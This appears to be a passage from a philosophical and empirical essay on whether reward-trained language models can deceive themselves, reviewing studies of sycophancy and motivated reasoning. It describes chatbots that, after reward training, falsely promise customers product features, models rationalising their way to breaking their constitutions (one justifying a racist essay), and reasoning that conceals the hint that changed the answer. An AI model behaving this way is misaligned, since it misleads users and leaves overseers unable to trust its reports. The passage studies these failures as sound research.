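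The reward signal is the weakest candidate for a motive. The finished chatbot never receives it, and developers who use direct preference optimization don't compute a separate reward. If a chatbot trained that way flattered its users, we would presumably want to explain its flattery the same way as any other chatbot's.

A learned pull and an aim of getting reward are harder to tell apart, because they can produce the same behaviour in training. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* describes how to predict what will drive a model's behaviour by asking which internal patterns would cause training to preserve them. A "fitness-seeker" aims at reward, or at something close to it such as influence after training. A "schemer" seeks that influence only as a means to some long-term goal. A "kludge" pursues a mix of things that happened to earn reward, such as being sycophantic to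 the user.

All of these would promise the customer 5G during training, but they would behave differently once circumstances changed. Suppose the chatbot learns that an inspector who can see the table will score the next conversation. If it aims at reward, it should now admit that the phone lacks 5G. If it has only acquired an inclination to please customers, it may well keep promising 5G. The post concedes that the method ignores how a model might change its aims by reflecting on them, which could matter more than anything the method includes.

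If the chatbot aimed to get reward, it would have a goal, but not an obvious motive for self-deception. The goal would give it a reason to *say* that the phone has 5G, but not to believe it. Accurate beliefs would even help, for instance in judging which claims a customer might check. In people, a false belief can make a false promise more convincing, because a salesman who knows he is lying may look nervous. But the simulated customer only reads text, and the words "yes, it has 5G" look the same whether or not the chatbot believes them.

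A learned pull towards agreement is more like Sid's desire, but not every pull is a motive. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes a case in which someone asked Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 whether 3 + 5 = 8. The model worked out in its chain of thought that the sum was correct, answered "No", and then corrected itself. The paper attributes this to a strong bias towards answering "No" to simple yes-or-no questions about arithmetic. The bias pulled the model towards "No", but nobody would suggest that the model wanted the sum to be wrong.

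The chatbot's "yes" could likewise come from a habit of saying "yes" whatever the question. We could begin to test this by reversing the question. If the chatbot says "yes" when the customer asks whether the phone has 5G, and "no" when she asks whether it lacks 5G, then it is biased towards the answer she wants to hear rather than towards the word "yes".

In *Defining Strategic AI Deception Through Generalized Propositional Attitudes*, Thormann proposes a deliberately undemanding notion of desire. A generalized desire is a state that combines with a belief-like state to cause behaviour that tends to bring about what the desire is for. Changing either state must be able to change the behaviour, and both states must exist because they were useful in training or because a designer intended them. A thermostat qualifies because whether it turns on the heating depends on both its target temperature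 and the temperature it measures. An alarm call that always makes an animal flee doesn't qualify, since nothing about it can vary independently.

A chatbot whose answers depended both on what a table listed and on what would please the customer could have a generalized desire to please. That desire would be a motive for self-deception only if it affected what the chatbot took the table to show. A thermostat's target, by comparison, affects when the heat turns on but not the temperature reading, so a thermostat set to 22 degrees doesn't misread an 18-degree room as warmer than it is.

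### A study of different modes of sycophancy

People may agree with someone because they want approval or because they dread an argument. If training leaves a language model with a pull towards agreement, that pull could resemble either motive. The second would fit the account based on error costs, since a state that treated contradicting the user as a bad outcome could lower the threshold for accepting what the user says.

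Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, looked for differences of this kind inside Gemma-2-9B-it, a nine-billion-parameter model from Google. They wrote 948 situations that put social pressure on the model and presented each under four sets of instructions. One set was neutral, and the other three gave the model a persona that would agree out of warmth, to win favour by flattery, or to avoid conflict. They built the personas from traits in a standard personality inventory. The conflict-avoiding persona, for example, was flexible, anxious and low in prudence.

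The personas produced similar text. Another language model read the answers and correctly identified which of five conditions they came from 57.8% of the time. It recognized the flattering persona in 72% of cases and the conflict-avoiding one in only 18.7%. Inside the model, however, simple probes distinguished the three personas perfectly from the fourteenth layer onwards.

Jain and colleagues then asked which persona the model most resembled under neutral instructions. The answer depended on whether they compared its activations or its text.

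| Closest persona | By activations | By text |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict avoidance | 84.7% | 20.8% |
| Flattery | 6.8% | 54.2% |
| Warmth | 8.6% | 25.0% |

They conclude that a model trained with RLHF avoids conflict by default rather than seeking approval, although the result looks like approval-seeking to a reader. If this were right, it would be a striking result for premise 3, because the model would have a specific motive that its words disguised.

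But "conflict avoidance" is largely an interpretation. The label comes from instructions that the experimenters wrote, and the measurements show only that the neutral activations were closer to those produced by the conflict-avoiding persona than to those produced by the other two. One of the three had to be closest, and all three were sycophantic. Jain and colleagues had predicted that it would be the conflict-avoiding persona. That persona gives hedged, cautious answers, as chatbots often do anyway, so it may have changed the model least. On their index of sycophancy, the neutral condition scored about 0.35, while the personas scored between 0.79 and 0.99, so the model wasn't especially sycophantic by default.

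Jain and colleagues also checked whether the modes were just a product of the persona instructions. In situations that created the pressure without any persona, probes still distinguished the modes with 96.7% accuracy. But the situations for different modes were worded differently, and Jain and colleagues acknowledge that the probes may have detected regularities in the wording rather than "genuine motivational states".

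They also tested whether the internal differences affect behaviour. Adding a persona's main activation patterns to a neutral run recovered 98% of the shift in behaviour for flattery and 86% for warmth, but only 40% for conflict avoidance. Removing the same patterns from runs with a persona changed little. The causal evidence is therefore weakest for conflict avoidance, the mode they take to be the default.

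Reward might not be responsible for the default. Jain and colleagues call it plausible that RLHF entrenched the default, but they studied one finished model and didn't compare it with the same model before RLHF. Their study gives good evidence that similar sycophantic answers can come from different internal states, but it doesn't establish that any of those states is a motive or that reward produced it.

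### The motives of a trained character

A motive may be easier to find in the character a chatbot plays. Marks and colleagues suggest that a language model learns in pre-training to simulate many kinds of people and fictional characters, because predicting what someone will write next often requires understanding what they believe and want. Post-training then selects and refines one character, the Assistant, which is the one users mostly deal with.

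On this view, each training example is evidence about what the Assistant is like. Models trained to write insecure code when nobody had asked for it also began to express a desire to harm people. Marks and colleagues reason that someone who secretly sabotages code is more likely to be malicious, so the training made the Assistant more malicious in general. When the users in the training examples explicitly asked for insecure code, the effect went away.

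The same reasoning applies to the shop. A shop assistant who says that a phone has 5G when the table lists it as absent might be a cheerful liar, or careless, or so eager to please that he sees what he hopes to see. Reward for the false "yes" would make the Assistant more like all three. Only the third is self-deceived, and the reward would not make the Assistant more like him than like the liar.

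Some evidence suggests that such traits are real states of the network. Marks and colleagues cite research that found activation patterns in a language model that respond to text about people being sycophantic. When researchers strengthened these patterns, the Assistant became sycophantic too.

Marks and colleagues also report an experiment in which a model's preferences seem to affect a prediction. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a message in which a user says that a coin will decide between two tasks, and cut the message off just before the result. One task, a harmless probability problem, was among those Claude most prefers. The other, a request for help with poisoning a city's water supply, was among those it least prefers. Heads meant the harmless task, and the model continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across fifty variants, some of which swapped heads and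 tails, it consistently favoured the outcome that led to the preferred task. Before post-training, the model usually gave each outcome about 50%.

This resembles wishful thinking, because the model has no evidence about the coin and yet gives the welcome result a higher probability. The unfinished message belonged to the user, which suggests that post-training can install a preference that affects more than the Assistant's own replies. But continuing a text isn't the same as forecasting a coin toss, and post-training may just have made the model less likely to produce text that leads to a harmful request. The preference also has nothing to do with pleasing anyone, so the experiment shows at most that a model can have the general kind of state that could motivate self-deception.

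A character's motive may not be the model's motive. In Jane Austen's *Emma*, Emma persuades herself that Mr Elton loves her friend Harriet, but Austen isn't deceived. Similarly, a network could portray a self-deceived Assistant without being self-deceived. The argument's premises, including premise 5, would then have to be about the Assistant, and it isn't clear that the Assistant always has the information stored in the network.

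Conversely, a system as a whole could behave as though it had an aim that none of its characters has. Marks and colleagues describe a model that developers have trained to keep users engaged. It might learn to switch between characters, none of which aims to keep the user engaged, until it finds one that holds the user's attention. Marks and colleagues don't rule this out, because they are unsure how much of a model's behaviour its characters explain.

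### The candidates and the checklist

The table compares each candidate with the five features of a functional motive. The entries for the last three candidates assume that the model has the state in question, which researchers haven't established for the shopping chatbot.

| Candidate | Favours an outcome | Affects how the model treats evidence | Varies with the stakes | Selective | Belongs to the believer |
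|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward signal | Yes | Only by changing parameters in training | Not after training | Not after training | No |
| Learned pull | Possibly | Unknown | Unknown | More so for agreement than for confidence | Yes |
| Aim of getting reward | Yes | No clear reason to | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Character's motive | Yes | Possibly | Possibly | Possibly | To the character |

A pull towards agreement operates only when the user has shown what she would like to hear, so it should not affect most other answers. Because a pull towards confidence could affect almost any answer, it looks more like a general miscalibration than a motive.

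The learned pull is the least understood candidate, but also the best one for the argument. It would belong to the model and could affect how the model treats evidence. Researchers could test this by changing what is at stake while keeping the table the same, or by reversing the reward in training to see whether the bias reverses too.

### Whether the model has been indoctrinated

Even if the model has a pull towards pleasing answers, one might object that the motive belongs to other people. Customers want to hear that the phone has 5G, and developers want satisfied customers. If the developers have trained the model to believe what suits them, it seems to be a victim of indoctrination.

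The chatbot in the shop is like a child who learns from adults' smiles which answers please them, although none of the adults is trying to teach the child anything false. The simulated customer wants a phone with 5G and doesn't want the chatbot to be wrong about which phones have it. She rewards the false promise because she can't see the table, so "indoctrination" is not quite the right word.

The usual reply is that people also get their motives from outside themselves. Evolution and upbringing gave Beth the wish to be her father's favourite, but the wish is still hers. According to *Two notions of a goal*, humans are born with very few goals, such as suckling, and learn the rest from feedback, and *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* attributes much of human motivation to culture. If a motive had to originate in the person who has it, hardly anyone could be self-deceived.

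Training may resemble upbringing more than evolution. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* points out that a language model learns human concepts such as helpfulness and honesty early in its development, because it is trained on human writing. Training can therefore use these concepts to shape the model's motives, as upbringing can with a child's, while natural selection could not. The essay accepts that a model could understand honesty without caring about it.

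This reply shows that a motive can come from outside, but not that training has given the model one, since training might have given it only a false belief. Suppose two women grew up in a sect that taught them its founder never lied. The first believes this because her teachers repeated it and she has never come across any reason to doubt it. The second also became deeply loyal to him. As an adult she finds letters that prove he lied, and her loyalty leads her to dismiss them as forgeries. The first woman has only been misled, while the second deceives herself, even though her teachers are responsible for her loyalty.

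Reward could give a language model a motive or act only as a cause. Thormann suggests that a false belief that every user's ideas are works of genius might be useful to a model trained to satisfy users. Such a model could praise a bad business plan without any motive to misjudge it, because it would be applying a general belief that training had given it.

Training could have taught the shop's chatbot one general falsehood, that phones in this shop have whatever customers ask for. It can't have taught the chatbot a separate falsehood about every phone, because the chatbot can be given a new table with each customer. If the chatbot relies on the general falsehood more than on the table, it will make the same false promises as a chatbot that misreads the table because of a pull towards pleasing people, but only the chatbot with the pull would have a motive of its own.

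## Telling a motivated bias from an unmotivated one

A prior belief and a wish can lead people to the same error, and psychologists have long struggled to tell which is responsible.

People tend to credit their successes to their own ability and blame their failures on circumstances. Suppose a student with years of good marks fails an exam and decides that it was unfair. She may believe this because she wants to be clever. But her record also makes an unfair exam more likely than a lack of ability, so a friend who knew her marks and didn't care about the answer might agree with her.

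In *Attribution Bias* (1982), the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Ariel Levi argued that the debate between motivational and cognitive explanations was inconclusive. Most self-serving errors can be explained either by a motive or by prior beliefs from which ordinary reasoning would lead to the same error. The two explanations are hard to separate because people often expect what they want.

Anderson and Slusher (1986) followed Tetlock and Levi's suggestion to build precise models of how people arrive at explanations instead of setting motives against reasoning. In their model, a motive influences which background knowledge people draw on, which in turn influences which explanation they pick. Kunda (1990) similarly argues that people who want to be accurate use the beliefs and strategies they consider most appropriate, while people who want a particular conclusion use those most likely to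 yield it. On both views, as in Mele's account, a motive can work through ordinary reasoning, so an experimenter has to change what people want without changing what they know.

### Waiting for a test result

Peter Ditto and David Lopez (1992) told people that they were testing them for a dangerous enzyme deficiency. Each person put a drop of saliva on a test strip and waited to see whether it changed colour. The researchers told some people that a change meant they had the deficiency, and others that it meant they were healthy. The strip was ordinary paper and never changed. People hoping for a change waited longer before accepting the result. Decision Science News' *Use of Differential Decision Criteria for Preferred and Nonpreferred Conclusions* quotes a newspaper article by the psychologist Dan Gilbert that describes the experiment.

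Everyone saw the same unchanging strip, so the difference must come from what it meant to them. People may demand more evidence for bad news because they don't want to believe it, as Mele's account would predict.

However, most people also expect to be healthy. Suppose someone thinks she has a 5% chance of the deficiency and that the test is right 90% of the time. After a bad result, the probability that she has it is

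(0.05 × 0.9) / (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.1) = 0.32

After a good result, the same calculation gives about 0.006. She is therefore almost certain after a good result but quite unsure after a bad one. Even if she didn't care which result she got, she would have more reason to keep watching the strip after a bad one. Edwards and Smith (1996) say it is widely accepted that people's prior beliefs affect how closely they examine new information, and a prior belief that one is healthy is an obvious example.

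A similar doubt applies to another experiment in Gilbert's article, in which people judged a student by turning over cards with information about him. Gilbert, quoted in Decision Science News, says that people who disliked the student stopped after a few cards, while those who liked him kept looking for something nice to say. Those who liked him may have wanted him to do well, but they may also have expected a likeable student to be capable and kept going because the cards surprised them.

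Both experiments changed how welcome the conclusion was, but they also changed how surprising it was. To separate these effects, an experimenter needs good and bad news that people consider equally likely.

### News that carries no information

Thaler (2020), in *The Fake News Effect*, found a way to do this for almost any question with a numerical answer. He asked people for their median, the number they thought the true answer was equally likely to be above or below. For one question, he told them that the American murder and manslaughter rate was 54 per million in 2008, before Barack Obama became president, and asked for the rate in 2016. He assumed that Republicans would want the rate to have risen and Democrats would want it to have fallen.

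If a woman guesses 50, she next sees either a message that the answer is greater than 50 or one that it is less. A computer randomly picks the source of the message, either True News, which sends only true messages, or Fake News, which sends only false ones. She doesn't know which source sent the message, and rates how likely it is to have been True News on a scale from 0 out of 10 to 10 out of 10.

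The message shouldn't affect her answer. True News reports "greater than 50" only if the rate is above 50, and Fake News reports it only if the rate is below 50. By her own estimate, each has a chance of one half, so the message is no evidence about which source sent it. The same goes for "less than 50".

Thaler writes the effect of a motive as an extra term in Bayes' rule:

log odds of True News after the message = log odds before it + log(probability of the message from True News / probability of the message from Fake News) + φ × (strength of the motive)

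Here φ is the person's susceptibility to motivated reasoning, and it is zero for someone who reasons without a motive. When the guess is her median, the ratio in the middle is 1 and its logarithm is zero, so only the motive can change her trust. This also rules out several unmotivated biases. For example, a person who gives too little weight to new evidence will treat both messages alike, because neither contains any evidence.

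Thaler ran the experiment online in 2018. His analysis covers 7,902 ratings on nine political topics from 897 people who preferred one of the two main American parties. Accurate answers improved their chance of a ten-dollar bonus. On average, they rated a message 9.1 percentage points more likely to come from True News when it favoured their own party's view than when it favoured the other party's. The standard error was 0.6 points, so the gap is very unlikely to be due to chance. The gap was larger for strong partisans, and it appeared again when Thaler repeated the experiment with new people a year later.

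He also included questions with no political side, such as the latitude of the centre of the United States. People trusted messages about these questions less than news that favoured their party and more than news that went against it. So they seem to have trusted welcome news too much and unwelcome news too little.

People also trusted Fake News 6 points more than True News on the political topics, but not on the neutral ones. This makes sense if wishes had already biased their guesses. If a Republican's guess is too high because he wants the rate to be high, Fake News will tell him "greater than", which is what he wants to hear.

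### What a Bayesian could still say

Thaler's argument depends on people stating their medians correctly. If a Republican gives 50 as her median but thinks there is a 54.5% chance that the rate is higher, she should trust "greater than 50" at 54.5% and "less than 50" at 45.5%, assuming the sources are equally likely. That 9-point gap is almost exactly what Thaler found. A fairly small mistake could therefore produce the whole effect without any motive, provided people generally made it in the direction unfavourable to their party.

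Thaler considers several mistakes of this kind. People might give their average estimate instead of their median, which would matter if they considered extreme values on one side more likely. But the result was similar among guesses that lay exactly halfway between people's upper and lower bounds. People might also guess badly on purpose to make the next question easier, but their guesses were no better in the first round, before they knew that a message would follow.

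Thaler concedes that one version would fit both his data and Bayes' rule. People might answer hastily at first, then move towards their party's view when the next page makes them think again. Our Republican says 50, reconsiders, and now leans towards 55, so she has good reason to trust a message that says "greater than 50". Thaler replies that people spent about as long on welcome messages as on unwelcome ones (14.6 seconds against 14.8). This doesn't quite meet the objection, because second thoughts could move people towards their party's view whichever message they saw. He also notes that this explanation overlaps with his own, since the second page may work by reminding people of what they would like to be true. But it might only remind them of more of what they have read, which could be one-sided for reasons unrelated to their wishes.

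Half of the people gave a second guess after the message, and they were more likely to move their guess toward the message when it favoured their party. This suggests they weren't just reporting things they didn't believe to support their party. Someone doing that could have stated the party line in the first guess, and would have had no reason to move further.

Another possibility is that people took "Fake News" to mean a source biased against their side. They would then find a favourable message from it especially convincing, as we might believe a rival who praises our work. If so, they should have revised their guesses more after favourable messages than after unfavourable ones they trusted equally. The difference was close to zero, although Thaler admits his data can't rule out that some people thought this way.

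These replies make a motive the most plausible explanation for much of the gap. But Thaler couldn't assign people their politics, and Republicans differ from Democrats in more than what they hope for. Mayraz avoided this problem in the price-chart experiment by paying some participants more when the price was high and others more when it was low. With a language model, an experimenter can go further and train the same model towards opposite preferences.

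### Opposite rewards for the same model

Howe and Carroll did this with Llama 3 8B Instruct. Following Kunda, they define motivated reasoning as reasoning towards a conclusion already in mind, for example by stressing the reasons for it and playing down the reasons against it.

For each training question, the model wrote sixteen responses, each with reasoning followed by an answer. The experimenters scored the responses and trained the model to favour the highest-scoring one over the lowest-scoring one. They went through the questions ten times, with new responses each time. Afterwards they gave the model new questions along with a "constitution", a list of principles that called for the opposite of what they had rewarded. They ran the experiment in five settings.

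| Questions | What the reward favoured | What the constitution called for |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | Complying | Avoiding harm |
| A safe option or a risky one | The safe option | The risky option |
| A safe option or a risky one | The risky option | The safe option |
| A payoff now or a larger one later | Now | Later |
| A payoff now or a larger one later | Later | Now |

In every setting, the model followed the constitution less as training went on, and its reasoning became more strained. One model justified writing a racist essay by reasoning that the essay would make people angry and that their anger would lead to social change. Another, whose constitution required it to consider long-term benefit, chose the immediate payoff and reasoned that it might not need the later one in a year.

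To measure this, Howe and Carroll had a larger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, score the reasoning from 1 for fully genuine to 5 for fully motivated. They told it to look for signs such as logical jumps and vague statements. The average score rose steadily over the ten rounds. One of the researchers then scored fifty responses by hand. The two sets of scores matched exactly in 27 cases and were within a point in 46, but in one case they were at opposite ends of the scale. This is good agreement, though all fifty responses came from a single round of a single setting. Howe and Carroll ran each experiment only once, so we don't know how much the results would vary between runs.

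The settings with opposite rewards are the most informative. An existing preference for caution in Llama could explain why one copy resisted instructions to take risks, but not why another copy, trained with the opposite reward, resisted instructions to play safe. Within each setting, the constitution and the test questions stayed the same as training continued. So the training very probably caused the rationalising.

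It is less clear whether the reward gave the model a motive, because Tetlock and Levi's sceptic could explain this result without one too. Ten rounds of reward for the safe option may have taught the model to believe that the safe option is the correct answer to questions like these, without making it want that to be true. The model would then discount contrary instructions because they conflicted with a prior belief it had strong reason to hold, much as people discount arguments against their existing opinions.

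A simpler possibility is that training fixed the conclusion and the model wrote whatever text led to it. The main version of the test may have encouraged this, because it asked the model to say what it believed the correct response was before going through the principles. When Howe and Carroll left out that step and told the model simply to follow the constitution, it obeyed more often. Rationalising still usually increased with training, but less smoothly.

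The judge's scores can't show whether the bias is motivated, because logical jumps and vague statements are signs of bad reasoning, whatever its cause. A model that disobeys instructions while claiming to apply them will also tend to produce such reasoning, and the scores rose as obedience fell.

The results also don't concern false factual beliefs. In the questions about risk, the risky option sometimes has the higher expected payoff and sometimes the lower, so recommending it isn't generally a factual mistake. The closest thing to a falsehood is the claim that the recommendation satisfies the constitution. Howe and Carroll point out that a model could sincerely accept its own distorted reasoning, and the text would then be an accurate record of a bad process. They don't test whether it does. Their experiment therefore further supports premise 2 but provides little evidence for or against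 premise 4, which requires the bias to affect the model's beliefs.

### Switching to a hinted answer

Factual questions would bring the test closer to self-deception. Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026), in *Catching rationalization in the act*, used multiple-choice questions on subjects including algebra, science and common sense. They asked a model each question without a hint, then once more for each possible answer, with a hint towards that answer. If the model originally chose A but switched to B when the hint favoured B, they called its reasoning motivated. If it stuck to A, they called it resistant, and if it chose B both with and without the hint, they called it aligned.

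Mirtaheri and Belkin tested three models with four to eight billion parameters. The hint was a statement that an expert thought the answer was B, an earlier reply in which the model had apparently chosen B, or formatting that labelled B as correct. The earlier reply produced the most switches and the label the fewest.

They then trained probes on the models' activations just before the reasoning began, to predict whether the model would switch. For the expert and the label, they excluded responses whose reasoning mentioned the hint. The probes' average scores for each model, paired with either a kind of question or a kind of hint, ranged from 65% to 82%. The score is how often a probe would rank a response that was going to switch as more likely to do so than one that wasn't, so guessing would score 50%.

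So the outcome was partly predictable before the model wrote any reasoning. We would expect this if the model settled on the hinted answer early and then wrote a justification for it. But the probe may instead have detected how unsure the model was, since an unsure model is easier to sway. Mirtaheri and Belkin cite research in which probes predicted from the question alone whether a model would answer correctly, so that kind of information does seem to be available to a probe.

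A more basic problem is that an expert's opinion is evidence. Imagine a model that has narrowed a question down to two answers and gives A a probability of 60% and B 40%. An expert who is right 80% of the time then says B. The probability of B becomes

(0.4 × 0.8) / (0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.2) = 0.73

The model should now switch to B, even if it has no stake in the answer. Its reasoning is motivated by Mirtaheri and Belkin's definition, but only in the sense that the hint changed its answer. The label raises the same problem, because an answer marked as correct often is correct. An earlier reply is weaker evidence, although a person might also assume that she had a good reason for what she said before.

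The hints were usually wrong, since the experimenters supplied one for every option. But a model given one question at a time has no evidence of that. The pattern of switches is also roughly what sensible updating would produce. Models followed hints least often on algebra problems, where they could work out the answer themselves, and much more often on common-sense questions.

The reasoning is still at fault for not mentioning the hint. A student who copies an answer from a neighbour and then writes out a derivation is misleading the examiner about where the answer came from. But an unacknowledged influence on a belief needn't be a wish, and the student may have copied the answer because he thought his neighbour was good at algebra.

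One way to separate wishes from evidence would be to compare how a model responds to an expert who says "the answer is B" and to a user who says "I don't know the answer, but I'm hoping it's B". The user's hope is little or no evidence for B, so a shift towards B in response to it would be harder to explain as good reasoning.

### How much yielding is ordinary updating

Researchers usually call it sycophancy when a chatbot gives up a correct answer because a user suggests a wrong one. In *It's Not Always Sycophancy*, Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026) suspected that chatbots sometimes do this because they are uncertain. They tested seven models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.4, on difficult questions in medicine, economics and business.

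To measure a model's uncertainty, the researchers asked it each question fifty or a hundred times and recorded how much its answers varied. They expressed this as entropy, which is zero if the answer is always the same and one bit if the model gives two answers equally often. Then they asked the model to choose between its answer and a new, incorrect option. The table gives the average percentage of cases in which the models switched.

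| Subject | All questions | Questions with no variation | Questions with some variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical diagnosis | 31.3 | 29.0 | 39.6 |
| Medical treatment | 26.6 | 24.5 | 35.1 |
| Economics | 12.6 | 10.1 | 37.6 |
| Business | 19.2 | 16.2 | 29.9 |

Models generally yielded more when they were unsure. In economics, Llama 3.3 70B switched 7% of the time when its answers had been consistent and 77% of the time when they hadn't. Olmo 3.1 32B, by contrast, rarely switched on business questions and did so about equally often in both cases.

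Ordinary updating would produce this kind of difference. Suppose a suggestion is four times as likely to be made if it is right as if it is wrong. A model that gives its own answer odds of 99 to 1 over the alternative should still favour it by about 25 to 1 after the alternative is suggested. If the odds start at only 1.5 to 1, the model should switch to the alternative.

The table also gives a rough estimate of how much of the yielding is due to uncertainty. If the models had always yielded at the rate for consistent answers, the overall rates would have been only 2 to 3 percentage points lower. By this measure, uncertainty accounts for about 7% of the yielding in diagnosis and 20% in economics, with the other two subjects in between. Guo and colleagues call the rest pure sycophancy, because the model gave up an answer it was certain of.

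This probably overstates how much of the yielding is sycophancy. A model that gives the same answer a hundred times may still be wrong, and it could have good reason to doubt itself on difficult medical questions. Similarly, a person might name the same city as a country's capital every time we ask and still defer at once to someone who has lived in that country.

The wording of the main test is another reason for caution. The model had to consider an alternative and choose between the two answers, but the prompt didn't mention anyone who believed the new answer or wanted it to be true. So it isn't obvious that the model switches to flatter the user. It might take the request to reconsider as a sign that its first answer was wrong, as pupils do when a teacher asks "are you sure?"

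Guo and colleagues also varied how plausible the suggestion was and who made it. Models generally yielded more to options they had themselves found plausible, and more when a senior economist or an attending physician endorsed the suggestion than when the user just mentioned it. Guo and colleagues interpret the effect of authority partly as a weakness that post-training creates. But a good reasoner would also give more weight to a plausible suggestion and to a specialist, so we can't infer much about motive from either effect.

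Psychologists distinguish people who conform to keep the peace from people who conform because they think others know better. Guo and colleagues suggest that a model's yielding is like the first kind when the model is certain of its answer and like the second when it is uncertain. The distinction is useful, but measuring uncertainty isn't enough to draw it. A timid person may give way on a question she finds difficult just to avoid an argument, and someone confident of her answer may give way because she has met a real expert. Guo and colleagues also tested only models that had completed post-training, and they acknowledge that finding out what post-training contributed would require a comparison with the models before that stage.

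### The missing experiment

A better test would give copies of the same model the same evidence, vary only which answers earned reward, and measure the effect on what the copies believe as well as what they say. Howe and Carroll's experiment with opposite rewards comes closest, but it measured the model's recommendations and arguments, not its beliefs. The simulated shop could be adapted for this test.

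The table in the shop shows whether a phone has 5G, which leaves little room for interpretation. The experimenters could replace it with reports from three reviewers, and tell the model that each reviewer is right 70% of the time and that half of the phones have 5G. They would then know what probability an unbiased reader of the reports should assign. If two reviewers say that a phone has 5G and one says that it doesn't, that probability is 70%.

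Next, a coin toss would decide whether each customer hopes for a phone with 5G or one without it, perhaps because she worries about battery life. One copy of the model would earn reward for the answer the customer hopes is true, another for the answer she hopes is false, and a third for accuracy, for instance under the Brier score. All three would see the same phones, reports and customers.

This arrangement has an advantage over rewarding one copy for "yes" and another for "no". A model that always earned reward for "yes" could learn that phones in this shop have 5G. Here "yes" and "no" are the rewarded answer equally often, so reward doesn't favour a belief about how common 5G is or a habit of saying one of the two words.

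Finally, the experimenters would compare what each copy told the customer with a separate measure of what it believed. They might use a probe, or a task that training never rewarded, such as deciding which phones to send to a warehouse that stocks only 5G models. Each copy would have to see the customer's hope during this task too, or the hope couldn't affect the result.

Suppose two of the three reviewers report 5G. The copy trained for accuracy should be about 70% confident of 5G whatever the customer wants. If reward for pleasing answers had biased the other copy so that it doubled the odds of whatever the customer hoped for, it would be 82% confident when the customer wanted 5G and 54% confident when the customer didn't. The copy trained to disappoint people should show the reverse. If these differences appeared only in what the copies told customers, reward would have changed their answers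 but not their beliefs.

A difference in belief still wouldn't prove a motive. The pleasing copy might only have learnt the false generalisation that phones tend to have whatever customers hope for. Varying the strength of the reviews wouldn't help rule this out, because Mayraz's formula implies that a wish can shift the odds in exactly the same way as a piece of evidence.

The experimenters might be able to tell the two kinds of bias apart by showing each copy a long record of past sales in which customers' hopes had no connection with whether phones had 5G. This record should weaken a mere false belief, but a pull towards the welcome answer might survive, because it could also affect how the model treated the record.

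| What reward has left in the model | What it tells customers | What it believes | After it sees the sales record |
|---|---|---|---|
| A readiness to say what pleases | Follows their hopes | Follows the reviews | Little change |
| A false belief that phones match customers' hopes | Follows their hopes | Follows their hopes | Both effects weaken |
| A pull that distorts its reading of evidence | Follows their hopes | Follows their hopes | Both effects tend to persist |

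Training might also make beliefs hard to correct for reasons unrelated to motives. To check this, the experimenters could train another copy, without any reward, on documents that state the same false generalisation, until its beliefs were equally biased. If that copy kept its belief just as firmly when shown the sales record, resistance to correction would not be evidence of a motive. If it accepted the correction and the copy trained to please did not, the difference would be hard to attribute to a prior belief alone. The experimenters would need to train several copies of each kind, since a single pair could differ by chance. This seems feasible for small models, as each of Howe and Carroll's training runs took about a day on four processors.

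## Whether the model believes the rewarded answer or only gives it

After training for customer satisfaction, the shopping chatbot often says that phones have 5G when they don't. It may believe these claims, or it may make them while still representing the phones as lacking 5G. Premise 4, that the bias reaches the model's beliefs, is true only if the chatbot believes the claims.

Premise 5, that the model's own information supports the true answer, also needs evidence when the model answers from memory, because training might have erased the fact.

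### What a state must do to count as a belief

*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* sets four requirements for a belief-like state: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. Each is a matter of degree. Suppose something inside the chatbot marks phones as having or lacking 5G. The marks should mostly match the table. A phone marked as having 5G shouldn't also be marked as lacking it. The same kind of state should work for televisions and vacuum cleaners. And the chatbot should rely on the marks, for instance when it decides which phone to recommend.

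Accuracy can't mean being right in every case, or false beliefs would be impossible. A state could be right about most products and wrong about the ones customers are hoping for, which is roughly the pattern self-deception would produce.

A successful probe doesn't show that a state meets these requirements, because true statements may differ from false ones in ways other than truth. "Paris is in France" is a more familiar sentence than "Paris is in Peru", and a probe might detect that familiarity rather than truth. To show that a model uses a state, researchers have to alter the state and see whether the answer changes. This is far easier with a language model than with a person, because researchers can edit the model's activations directly.

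To count as a belief, a state must also be defective if it is false. *Are language models rational?* suggests that a model's states can acquire this standard from training that rewards truthful answers, although human judges can only reward what they think is true. On this theory, the reward in the shop is a poor source of beliefs, because the simulated customer couldn't see the table, and a state that led to a pleasing falsehood did as well in training as one that led to a pleasing truth. If the chatbot has beliefs about phones, they presumably came from earlier training. Prolonged reward for pleasing answers might even turn those beliefs into states of another kind, rather than into false beliefs.

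### What the chatbot promised

In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang and colleagues compared the chatbot's promises both with the table and with a measure of its beliefs. They started from 1,200 shop scenarios and, in each one, looked at the cheapest of the three products, because a customer is happiest if the cheapest product has the feature she wants. They made three versions of every scenario. The table listed the feature as present, left it unspecified, or listed it as absent. Another language model then read the chatbot's reply and recorded what it had claimed. These are the percentages of replies that said the product had the feature:

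| What the chatbot's table listed | Llama-3-8B before training | Llama-3-8B after | Llama-2-7B before | Llama-2-7B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature present | 87.5 | 97.8 | 76.5 | 94.5 |
| Feature unspecified | 20.9 | 84.5 | 22.3 | 79.1 |
| Feature absent | 11.8 | 67.9 | 18.8 | 70.9 |

In one scenario, a customer wants a microwave with a quick-start button, and the table doesn't show whether the cheapest microwave has one. Before training, the chatbot said that this was unclear and recommended a more expensive microwave. After training, it said that all three microwaves had the button and recommended the cheapest.

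False promises became very common in both models after training. When the feature was absent, Llama-3-8B said so in 61.9% of its replies before training, but in only 25.8% afterward. The models standing in for customers gave the highest satisfaction rating to more than 80% of replies after training.

The table still had some influence on the trained chatbot, which promised the feature 97.8% of the time when it was present and 67.9% of the time when it was absent. Liang and colleagues measured the association between table and claim with Cramér's V, which ranges from 0 (no association) to 1 (perfect association). It fell from 0.575 to 0.269. They describe the chatbot as largely indifferent to the truth, which seems slightly too strong for an association that is weak but well above zero.

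Training also raised the odds of a false promise more when the table left the feature unspecified (about 21-fold) than when the table listed it as absent (about 16-fold). A dishonest salesman would probably behave like this, since he would bluff more readily when he might turn out to be right. But people also seem to deceive themselves more easily when the evidence is ambiguous, as Lauria and Galeotti hold. So we can't tell from this pattern whether the chatbot believed its promises.

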